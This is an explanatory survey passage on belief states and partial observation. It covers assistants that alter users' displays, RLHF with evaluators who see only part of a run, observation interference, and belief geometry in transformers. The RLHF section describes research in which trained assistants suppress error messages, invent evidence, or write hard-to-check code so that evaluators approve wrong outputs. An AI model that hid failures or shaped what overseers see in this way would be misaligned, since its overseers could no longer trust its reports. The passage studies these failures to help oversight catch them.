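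In the driving game, the picture ran normally for five time steps and then froze for five. The assistant received the same frozen picture, but it used the user's latest steering to predict the car's position and showed an image of that. Users rated their ability to keep the car on the road at an average of 1.67 out of 7 without the assistant and 3.75 with it. Half of the drivers had the assistant first and half had it second, so practice can't easily explain the improvement.

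The assistant modeled these drivers as treating every image as current. The drivers knew about the delay and could describe O correctly, but they still couldn't use it to steer. Without the assistant, they gave an average rating of 6.83 out of 7 for being able to tell that the picture was sometimes late.

#### Tasks in which the assistant learns

The navigation task took place on a 25-cell grid, where the user could face in any of four directions. A line of text named one object in front of the user, who had to use a map to work out where he was and then walk to a goal. There were 26 unique objects that were left off the map, 26 kinds of object that were on the map but appeared in several places, and 26 unique objects that were on the map.

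An assistant that assumed users knew everything kept naming unique objects that they couldn't find on their map. The learning assistant estimated one number between 0 and 1, the weight users gave to objects missing from the map. It correctly arrived at 0 and from then on named only unique objects that were on the map. Users then reached the goal faster than they did with no assistant or with the one that assumed they knew everything.

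This is good evidence that the method can find an error in Ô from behaviour, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had created the error themselves and given the assistant a model that could describe it exactly with a single unknown. They also pooled data from several users because each user's data were too noisy to learn from separately.

In the landing task, any errors in the users' observation models were their own, not planted by the researchers. Users fired thrusters to keep a spacecraft level, judging its tilt mainly from an indicator line because the researchers had blended the craft into the background. The researchers suspected that people underestimate small tilts. The assistant fitted a curve from the indicator's angle to the angle each user seemed to perceive, then used the curve in reverse to choose what to display. If it estimated that a user perceived 10° as 5°,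 it would show 10° when the real tilt was 5°. For most users, it learned to exaggerate the tilt, by an amount that varied from person to person.

The craft tilted less with the assistant, and users found it easier to tell when it was tilted. Their ratings of whether they could straighten it in time hardly changed (4.42 without assistance and 4.58 with it). This task comes closest to correcting a natural error in a person's observation model, and its result is the weakest of the last three.

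In both learning tasks, people used the assistant last because it had to learn from the earlier attempts. Reddy and colleagues argue that practice was not an important factor, since performance was roughly level before the assistant was introduced and then improved sharply. This is reasonable, but a comparison group that kept playing without the assistant would have been better evidence.

### Did the users' beliefs improve?

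The study measured people's performance but not their beliefs, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may have come from something other than corrected beliefs. In the landing task, a user might judge the tilt correctly but not bother to react until it looks serious. The assistant would model this user as underestimating tilt, and exaggerating the indicator would help even though the user's belief was correct. Beliefs and goals are confounded again here, because the assistant knew that the user wanted to stay level but not how much a small tilt bothered them.

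The researchers could read simulated users' beliefs directly. They simulated a blind person navigating one floor of a house by listening to descriptions of nearby objects. There were 1,640 possible combinations of position and direction, and the person could take in only one object at a time. Without the assistant, that object was chosen at random from those in view and was often a wall or a floor. The assistant tended to choose distinctive objects, such as a shower or gym equipment.

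| | Reached the goal | Steps taken | Log-likelihood of the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random object from those in view | 73% | 71 | −1.70 |
| Assistant | 100% | 39 | −0.72 |
| Randomly generated message | 2% | 100 | −20.44 |

A log-likelihood of −1.70 corresponds to a typical probability of 18% for the person's true position and direction, and −0.72 corresponds to 49%. So in this simulation the assistant improved the person's beliefs as well as their performance. But Reddy and colleagues gave the assistant the simulated person's exact belief update, so the experiment shows how well the method can work with a correct model of the user but doesn't test whether it can learn one. The last row shows how much harm false messages can do when they are chosen without considering the user's belief.

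### When the assistant is wrong

The assistant passes its own belief on to the user, including any errors, but the belief doesn't have to be perfect to help. In the driving game, people drove better with predicted images than with frozen ones, even though the predictions contained mistakes. In simulations with longer delays, the predictions became less accurate and performance fell, but the assisted simulated driver still did better than the unassisted one.

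But the assistant does have to infer the state better than the user does, and it may not. Suppose the room with the tiger has the echo, and the player knows about it but the assistant doesn't. When the tiger is on the right, the assistant will gradually become certain that it is on the left and will choose sounds that make the player believe the same. Without the assistant, the player would have worked out where the tiger was. He also can't check the assistant's belief against the evidence, because he never hears the original sounds.

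An assistant with a wrong model of the user can mislead someone who would otherwise have been right. If it thinks she underestimates tilt when she reads the indicator correctly, its exaggeration will give her a false belief. An assistant that is unsure about the user could exaggerate less, but the method Reddy and colleagues describe picks the single most likely model and acts as if that model were certain.

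#### When people adapt

The method also assumes that the user's belief update stays the same once the assistant starts changing what they see. Reddy and colleagues report that when people did adapt, it tended to help. In the landing task, however, people had only ten assisted attempts of ten seconds each, less than two minutes in total, to get used to the new indicator.

Over a longer period, the effect should depend on how good the correction is. Suppose a user reads 10° as 5°, and the assistant shows 10° whenever the real tilt is 5°. She now reads the tilt correctly from this display. Like the agent that never tries the other door, she will only get feedback that confirms her model, so she will have no reason to change it.

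If the assistant exaggerates too much, she will learn from feedback to discount the indicator. The assistant's model of her will then be out of date until it relearns from her new behaviour. The two could eventually settle, or they could keep adjusting to each other.

#### A display that is false

The exaggerated tilt indicator shows a larger angle than the spacecraft's actual tilt. This may make the user's belief more accurate, but it could mislead anyone else who relies on the same display. An instructor who reads the indicator correctly would think the craft was tilting by 10° when it was tilting by 5°. If a fault switches the assistant off, the user goes back to underestimating the tilt, perhaps without noticing the change.

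Not all of the assistant's changes were of this kind. It gave people identifying digits true information in a better order, and in the navigation task it left out landmarks that the user couldn't use. The predicted images in the driving game were guesses, but they could have been labelled as guesses and still helped the driver. Labelling the tilt indicator as exaggerated would be more of a problem, because a user who knew might start to correct for it.

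The mathematics would also work with a target belief that the assistant doesn't hold, so an assistant with a reason to hide something could use it to make the user believe whatever suited the assistant.

### Explaining, training or showing the belief

Instead of changing the observations, a designer can change the person's Ô, and sometimes an explanation is enough. In the navigation task, the users' model was wrong because their map was incomplete. A designer who inferred from their behaviour that they ignored 26 of the objects could add those objects to the map. The inference would show what needed explaining, and the observations could stay the same.

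Explaining how a signal works helps less when people already know. The drivers knew their picture was delayed, Massey and Wu's participants could see what the urns contained, and Enke's participants knew how the computer selected their signals. They all had trouble using this information, and repeating it would probably not have helped much.

Practice with feedback can change how people use a signal, as it did in the mirror experiments. Training takes time and requires someone to know the true state, at least during practice. But the improvement doesn't depend on a program that might fail, and training one person doesn't mislead others who look at the same display.

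A program can also leave the observations unchanged and show the user its belief next to them. Stankiewicz and colleagues' display of possible positions did this, and people navigated much better with it. The program showed nothing false and didn't need a model of the user's errors. The display suited that task because there was no noise and people could take their time. A driver steering around a bend can't stop to study a map of probabilities, and a single predicted image is much easier to act on.

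Reddy and colleagues compared their assistant only with displays that gave no such help. They didn't compare it with longer practice, a better explanation or a display of the assistant's belief, so a designer can't use their results to choose between the assistant and these alternatives. For equipment that people use every day, it would be particularly useful to switch the assistant off at the end of the experiment and see whether users land better or worse than they did at the start.

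## People judging an AI system from partial observations

When a person judges an AI system, the hidden state is what the system did, and the person may see only part of it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early case from 2017 in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers approved because they thought the hand had grasped it.

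Developers use people's judgements to train the AI system, so its later behaviour depends on how people interpreted what they saw before. In the tiger problem, by contrast, the tiger's position doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the sounds.

### Training on human feedback

Developers have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An evaluator compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program finds a reward function that predicts many such choices, and further training adjusts the system to maximize that reward. Developers usually assume the softmax rule, under which the evaluator prefers run **s** to run **s'** with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(G(**s**) − G(**s'**)))), where a run is the whole sequence of states and G is its total discounted reward.

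If evaluators see every state and follow this rule, enough comparisons determine G up to a constant. Adding a constant to every run doesn't change which policy is best, so the system can learn what the evaluators want.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations **o**. She forms a belief B(**s'**|**o**) about which run produced them, and rates what she saw by the average return under that belief:

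G_obs(**s**) = Σ B(**s'**|**o**) G(**s'**)

Here **s** is the real run, **o** is what she sees of it, and the sum covers every possible run **s'**. The formula assumes that each state always produces the same observation, although different states may share an observation.

Standard RLHF omits this step and treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so the program learns G_obs instead of G. The system should maximise J, the average of G over the runs its policy produces, but training maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good those runs look to the evaluator.

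### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use two measures of how far the evaluator is wrong about a policy. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which G_obs exceeds G, counting zero for runs that she doesn't overrate. The underestimation error E⁻ is the average amount by which G exceeds G_obs, counted in the same way. They define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which here is the best policy under J:

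- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy.

Neither definition mentions intentions. A system can meet the first one simply because training favoured behaviour that evaluators overrate.

Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must show at least one of these failures if it is best under J_obs but not under J, and the reference policy isn't best under J_obs. This is because the definitions give J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻ for every policy. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the reference policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ must be lower.

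#### Hiding a failure

Suppose an AI assistant installs a driver, which always succeeds and gives a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install a program that needs the driver. The program's installation succeeds half the time, for a reward of 10. A failure gives a reward of −5 if the error message appears in the log and −6 if the assistant has suppressed it. The evaluator sees only the log, where successes appear whether or not the assistant suppresses errors.

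If the log shows nothing after the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. She therefore rates this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. She rates a log with an error message at 1 − 5 = −4.

| Assistant's policy | True value (J) | Value to the evaluator (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try the program and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
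| Try the program and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that suppresses errors. This policy shows deceptive inflation, because its overestimation error E⁺ is 1.5, while the best policy's is zero. Under the same rewards, suppressing errors stops being advantageous only if the evaluator thinks the probability of a failure, given a silent log, is above 5/6.

#### Proving a success

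Now suppose that the ordinary log records only failures. The assistant can switch on a detailed log that also records successes, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. Excluding the driver, a success is worth 5 with the ordinary log and 4 with the detailed one, and a failure is worth −1. The installation again succeeds half the time. This sceptical evaluator thinks an ordinary log with no recorded failure means success with probability 0.1, so she rates such a log at 0.5.

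| Assistant's policy | True value (J) | Value to the evaluator (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 0 | 0.5 |
| Try the program with the ordinary log | 2 | −0.25 |
| Try the program with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training selects the detailed log, an example of overjustification. The evaluator's estimate is now accurate, but she has to read a log that isn't worth her time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

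Trusting the assistant more doesn't help. If the evaluator thinks a silent log means success with probability 0.9, she rates it 4.5, so the assistant learns in training to stop after installing the driver and get credit for a program it never tried to install.

Being more suspicious doesn't always help either. Suppose that, in the task with suppressed errors, the program installs only 10% of the time. The assistant should then stop after the driver, but no level of suspicion leads it to do so. Trying to install the program with errors suppressed produces either the same silent log as stopping or a log that shows a success, so it always looks better than stopping.

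### Where the wrong assumption enters

The evaluator who rated a silent log at −2 assumed a 50% chance that it hid a failure, whatever the assistant's policy. But when the assistant always tries the program and suppresses errors, a silent log always means failure. If she knew this, she would rate it at −5, below the −4 for a visible failure, and the assistant would no longer gain by suppressing errors.

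Whether the installation worked is the hidden state, and the assistant's treatment of errors is part of the true observation model O. Training changes O, while the evaluator keeps the same Ô. Like the agent whose companion passes on only some of the sounds, she interprets the log as if no one had chosen what to include.

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the system's exact policy and how the world works, and updates by Bayes' rule. They call this case unrealistic, but real evaluators may fall somewhere between full knowledge and a belief that never changes. An evaluator who compared many logs might notice that something was wrong. If the program fails half the time, she should see about as many error messages as successes, but an assistant that suppresses errors never produces any. The evaluator in the model rates each run separately and never makes this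 comparison.

### What the feedback reveals if the belief is known

If the program were given the evaluator's beliefs after each log, it could stop treating her ratings as if she had seen everything. For example, the sceptical evaluator rates a silent log at 0.5 and gives success a probability of 0.1. If the program has that probability and has already calculated from other logs that stopping is worth 0, it can infer that she values a success at 0.5/0.1 = 5. It will then train the assistant to use the ordinary log.

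This doesn't always work. In the task with suppressed errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two equally likely when she sees a success. If the program adds 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtracts 100 from the reward for success with errors shown, all her ratings stay the same. No amount of feedback can rule out this altered reward function, and an assistant trained on it would suppress errors.

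Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Let **B** be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each run. Apart from a constant, a wrong return function fits all her choices if and only if it differs from the true one by some G' that meets two conditions:

- **B**G' = 0, so the difference averages to zero under her belief after every observation sequence.
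- G' is itself a discounted sum of rewards for individual states.

They call the set of all such differences the ambiguity. In the task with the detailed log, the ambiguity contains only zero, because the second condition links the runs that the evaluator confuses to runs she can identify.

Lang and colleagues simulated both tasks in two settings each. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases. A program given the evaluator's belief found it in three, although they attribute one success to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the assistant still suppressed errors. They also give an example in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does, so a program given the belief still needs a safe way to choose among them.

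#### When the belief is only roughly known

Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred returns. The permitted error may be very small in practice. If the program assumes that the sceptical evaluator gives success a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, it infers that she values a success at 2.5. The detailed log, with its visible reward of 4 for success, then looks better again. The program chooses the ordinary log only if it assumes a probability below 0.125.

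An observer would find it hard to estimate a belief this precisely from the ratings alone. The evaluator who rates a silent log at −2 gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.5 and a penalty of 6, but she would give the same rating with a probability of 0.3 and a penalty of 10. As with the tiger player whose penalty was unknown, the observer can't separate her beliefs from her preferences.

### Beliefs about features

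Lang and Forré suppose that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability, because a real evaluator doesn't assign probabilities to every possible run. Each run has a list of true feature strengths, and the evaluator has a list of the strengths she believes are present. Her rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much she values that feature.

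A designer who knows both lists can find the values by solving linear equations. This works if the true feature list for any possible run is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of the lists the evaluator believes in for the examples she is shown. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs complete when it meets this condition.

In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. None of her ratings then depends on vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours vulnerable code fits them as well as the correct one does. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that she does notice solves the problem. If she gives 1 to the valid code whose vulnerability she missed and −4 to otherwise identical code whose vulnerability she spots, the program can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 to her and apply this to the code she misjudged.

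The method therefore allows for an evaluator who sometimes sees incorrectly, but it needs another source for the true features of the code, including the vulnerability she missed. This makes it more useful when the designer can measure the features but doesn't know how much people value them.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the designer know the evaluator's exact belief model. A broader model can replace it if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the designer may need ratings on more varied examples. They tentatively suggest building the broader model from a large AI model, because researchers have had some success translating such models' internal representations into features people understand.

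### Evaluators misled by trained models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a system's mistakes harder for real people to detect. They compared language models before and after training on two tasks for which they knew the correct answers:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
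- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgements. They trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward learned from general preferences between chatbot answers and the other with a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. In the table, approval means the evaluator thought the model's output was correct. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

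| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate. When a model was trained with the reward learned from judgements of arguments, its evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

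The trained reading model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs more often passed the evaluators' own tests. This fits the pattern of deceptive inflation, even though the evaluators had the whole passage or program, because they could check only part of it in a few minutes.

The programming result depends on the reward that Wen and colleagues chose. They didn't have enough human judgements to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing harder tests didn't increase the reward, so it isn't surprising that the model's programs didn't become more correct. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to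 the 0.63 between evaluators, which suggests that the imitation was fairly good.

The evaluators also had little chance to adapt. Wen and colleagues didn't tell them which model had produced an answer, and each evaluator saw a question only once. This makes the comparison fair and resembles the fixed belief in Lang and colleagues' model. But someone who used one system every day and later learned which answers were wrong might become more sceptical. The AI models were also small and old by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people misjudge newer systems.

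Looking inside a model does not always make up for what evaluators cannot see. Wen and colleagues tested a method for finding signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It did no better than chance on the errors in this experiment, although it had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### An assistant with the same goals

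In all of these cases, the system's training objective differs from what the evaluator wants. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether a system would still withhold observations if it had exactly the same goals as the person. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what is rewarded. In the partially observable version, each may also see things that the other can't.

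Emmons and colleagues say that the assistant interferes with observations if it could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second.

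If the person sees everything the assistant sees, there is always a best pair of policies without interference. In one example, a program installs correctly half the time, and the person decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the program works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the program works and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares her reward therefore turns the log on, even though it may reveal a failure.

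#### When the assistant knows more

Suppose instead that the person is choosing which version of a program to install. She sees a list of versions, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. If the list has four versions and one is compatible, she has a 25% chance of choosing correctly from the full list. If the assistant can't send her a message but can remove items from the list, it should remove the three incompatible versions.

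This only appears to contradict the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Removing items, taken alone, makes the list less informative. But the assistant removes only incompatible versions, so under this policy the person can learn something from the shorter list that they couldn't learn from the full one. When Emmons and colleagues compare whole policies instead of single actions, they find that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. In this sense, the theorem extends to two agents with the same goal.

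The person doesn't need to know the policy in this example, because she can pick from whatever appears on the list. If she does know it, she can also form correct probabilities about the world despite the missing items, so Emmons and colleagues call the assistant's behaviour interference, not deception. In Lang and colleagues' analysis, J_obs also equalled J when the evaluator knew the policy.

If the assistant can send messages, it can leave the list complete and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with free and unlimited messages to the person never needs single actions that interfere. They add that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

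#### When the assistant needs to learn

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both have fast CPUs but differ in brand, which matters little to her. The assistant will later choose a computer for her and needs to know whether she prefers a fast CPU or a fast GPU. It can make one of the two computers appear to have a fast GPU instead of a fast CPU and watch which one she picks.

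If she chooses only by immediate outcome, the assistant learns nothing useful from her choice between the two real options, so its best response is to show her the false option. This is interference even when Emmons and colleagues compare whole policies. A person who acted optimally could avoid the interference by using her choice as a code, for example by picking the first computer to mean "graphics". But both sides would need to know the code, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

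Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is unnecessary if the person and the assistant can communicate in both directions. She can then state her preference and still choose the computer she likes better. They defend the example by saying that asking her before every decision would be tedious. This may be true, but the assistant could ask once about processors and remember the answer.

#### When the person chooses noisily

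Even if neither side has private information, the assistant may withhold details from someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better.

Suppose she follows the softmax rule with β = 1. After reading the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, and earns 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore give her the summary.

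The summary's advantage is small and depends on how noisy her choices are. With β = 0.1, the same calculation gives 2.39 for the summary and 2.60 for the manual, because a very noisy chooser benefits from knowing when the stakes are high. The softmax rule also leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which seems a more likely reason for a real person to do better with a summary.

Emmons and colleagues explored the trade-off in a simulation with five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The person could see one number for each product. The assistant could see the other number for some products, and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products lowered the average reward. When it could see its number for two products and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. When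 the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products kept her from using what she knew.

#### Telling help from concealment

These results assume that the assistant plays optimally and shares the person's goals, which the person may not be able to check. A list without incompatible versions may look the same as one from which a system has removed the versions that would expose its mistakes.

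Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere with what the user sees and let the user override the interference. The user would learn part of the assistant's policy from a notice such as "incompatible versions hidden", and could check it with an option to show the full list. But an assistant that can display this notice could also leave the incompatible versions on the list and mark them.

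## Belief states in AI systems

AI systems act on partial observations too. An assistant that installs software reads error messages and file listings, and has to infer from them what state the computer is in. As the tiger problem showed, behaviour alone often can't settle whether an agent holds a belief state. Three tests look further:

- Reading: a researcher can find a probability distribution over the hidden states inside the system.
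- Updating: this distribution changes after each action and observation as the Bayes filter prescribes.
- Use: the system's actions depend on the distribution, so changing it changes what the system does.

Even the five-state controller passes all three tests in the standard tiger game. Its memory states correspond to beliefs of 0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97, it moves between them as the filter would, and its current state determines its action. It fails only when something changes, such as the starting odds, so the tests are more informative outside the conditions a system was designed or trained for.

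### Networks trained to predict

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) in a sequence. Suppose the tokens come from a hidden Markov process, which is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. A hidden state changes at random, and the probability of each token depends on that state. To predict the next token as well as possible, the network needs the equivalent of a belief about the hidden state.

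In this example, a tiger swaps sides with probability 0.3 before each sound, and an observer only listens. The table gives every belief the observer can reach when the latest sound came from the left.

| Number of sounds | Possible beliefs that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.76, 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.74, 0.79, 0.90, 0.92 |

Each new sound splits every point into two nearby ones, so the beliefs form pairs within pairs. If the splitting continues forever, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Researchers call the set of reachable beliefs the belief state geometry of the process.

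Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for such a pattern inside a network:

1. They trained a transformer to predict tokens from a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form an intricate fractal.
2. They recorded the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at every position in every input.
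3. They looked for a linear projection, meaning a set of weighted sums of these numbers, that would reproduce the correct beliefs.

The projection closely resembled the predicted fractal, and a closer match went with better predictions. The network received no explicit information that there were hidden states. This result is strong evidence that the network's beliefs can be read from its activations. Because the match covered all positions, it also shows that those beliefs updated roughly correctly on this process.

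Reading a belief from a network can be easier than it sounds, though, because the belief can sometimes be calculated from the network's prediction. In the example of the moving tiger, an observer with belief p should expect the next sound to come from the left with probability 0.36 + 0.28p, so anyone who knows this probability can solve for p. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a matrix to convert beliefs into next-token probabilities. When that matrix can be inverted, finding the belief in a network shows little more than finding the prediction there.

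A harder case is a process in which two beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Shai and colleagues showed that a transformer with the lowest possible prediction error must represent the probabilities of the entire future. This is more surprising for a transformer than for a network that has to carry everything forward in memory, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens.

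#### Departures from exact updating

The Bayes filter goes through the tokens in order, while a transformer processes them in parallel, using attention layers that let each position collect information from earlier ones. Simply adding a fixed contribution for each earlier token can't reproduce the beliefs in the table, because the effect of one sound depends on the others. Suppose the last of three sounds came from the left. Changing the first sound from right to left then raises the final belief by about 5 percentage points if the middle sound came from the right, but by only about 2 if it came from the left.

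*Constrained belief updates* attributes patterns in the intermediate layers of transformers to limits on how they can update beliefs. In its account, attention builds the full belief geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs. A researcher who tests an early layer may therefore find a predictable distortion of the Bayes filter, even if the network's final prediction is close to correct. The paper adds that researchers have also found linear belief geometry in recurrent networks, so the geometry does not depend on attention.

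*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to processes where a more general "predictive vector" replaces the belief. Contexts with nearby vectors must lead to similar predictions. As with predictive state representations, the vector's numbers need not be probabilities. This complicates the reading test, because the training data only constrain the network's predictions. If two sets of hidden states give every token sequence the same probability, the researcher chooses which set the network's beliefs are said to be about.

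The paper's main claim is that transformers divide what they represent into factors. This resembles the factored beliefs of Boyen and Koller, which lose any correlations between the factors.

All these networks learned their process during training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* makes the same claim for language models that first encounter the process in their prompt. This is a more demanding test, because such a model has to work out the transition and observation probabilities from the same tokens it uses to track the state. It faces the same problem as the tiger agent that had to learn how reliable its hearing was.

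Showing that a network uses a belief state is harder when the network only predicts. A projection of its activations can match the belief state well even if later layers don't use that information. A direct test would be to shift the activations to those of a different belief and check whether the predictions change to match.

### Networks trained to act

A recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning chooses actions using a memory, which is a list of numbers. It computes the new memory from the old one and the latest observation, which is also the form of the belief update. Training adjusts this computation to increase reward, so it doesn't favor keeping a part of the belief that never affects the best action.

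In 2022, Gaspard Lambrechts, Adrien Bolland and Damien Ernst trained recurrent networks to estimate the values of actions in several POMDPs, and measured how much information the networks' memories contained about the correct beliefs. This information increased during training, and networks with more of it earned more reward. Information about beliefs over variables that didn't affect the best action decreased. The correlation with reward suggests that the networks used these beliefs, but doesn't prove it.

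The result also shows why a network trained to act may fail the reading test without being badly designed. In the standard tiger problem, such a network could earn the maximum reward with only the controller's five memory states.

### Why a text history is not a belief state

An agent built on a language model usually works from a transcript. After each step, a program adds the latest action and observation to the transcript, and the model reads all of it before choosing the next action. The transcript contains the information needed to compute a belief, but the model has to compute it again at every step.

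In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) formalize the difference by requiring an agent that acts on its belief to choose each action with the same probability after any two histories that lead to the same belief. In the standard tiger problem, "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a belief of 0.97. As texts they differ in length and order, so a language model may respond to them differently. A long transcript may also exceed the amount of text the model can read, so that the agent loses its earliest observations.

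By this argument, a transcript doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. A language model could still behave consistently by computing the right belief from either text, so researchers have to measure whether models do.

### Belief inertia

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive an observation and then reason as if they hadn't. In their example, an agent sees a knife on a table and concludes that it still needs to find a knife. They found that this error was common in the agents' failed attempts at ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark of household tasks.

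Researchers read an agent's belief by adding a yes-or-no question to its transcript, such as whether the key is in the box. They took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then subtracted the same difference for the question without the transcript. The result gives the belief's direction (yes or no) and rough strength, but not a probability.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 100 cases in which trained agents had ignored an observation. Before the action that led to the observation, the agents favored neither possibility. After the action, but before seeing its result, they held a strong and mistaken belief. The observation then moved this belief slightly in the right direction, but the belief stayed wrong on average. In Bayes filter terms, the prediction was too confident and the correction too weak. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

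The average doesn't measure how often agents update badly, because the researchers selected cases in which something had already gone wrong. We also can't tell from it whether the agents trusted the observation too little or were so sure of their action's result that a reasonable correction wasn't enough. These two causes are hard to tell apart in people as well.

Wang and colleagues then added a description of the true state to the transcript. The agents now answered the questions correctly, and their success rate on these cases rose markedly. This is some of the best evidence that a language-model agent's actions depend on its beliefs. But the added text could have helped in another way, such as by repeating a fact that was easy to miss in a long transcript. A cleaner test would be to change the model's internal activations while leaving the text alone.

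The proposed remedy is to make the agent write down what it expected, whether the new observation matches that expectation, and what it now believes. The agent has already seen the observation when it writes the expectation, so this isn't a true prediction. The table shows success rates on tasks unlike those in training, for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments.

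| Model and method | ALFWorld, before and after | ScienceWorld, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 47.6%, 49.8% | 57.8%, 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8%, 79.1% | 52.8%, 70.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 44.0%, 49.3% | 42.9%, 50.3% |

The small trained models gained more than the large prompted one. This could mean that larger models need less help with their beliefs, or that agents have to be trained on the procedure before it helps much. This comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the models differed in both size and training.

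### Giving the agent a belief

Another approach is to keep the belief outside the language model. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine is a program that runs the Bayes filter with a known transition and observation model. At each step it gives the language model a list of states with their probabilities, and nothing else about the past.

They tried it on the tiger problem with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each game began with one sound and ended when the agent opened a door. They compared three agents over the same 40 games:

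| What the agent sees | Correct doors | Average number of listens | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest sound | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| A belief it writes in its own words | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Probabilities from the Bayes filter | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.1 |

The first two agents opened a door at once in every game, though even an agent that weighs its one sound correctly should listen again. They therefore chose the wrong action before they had more than one sound to combine. The filter agent had an easy choice because it was told to pick the action with the best immediate reward under the probabilities shown, which in this game means waiting for a lead of two.

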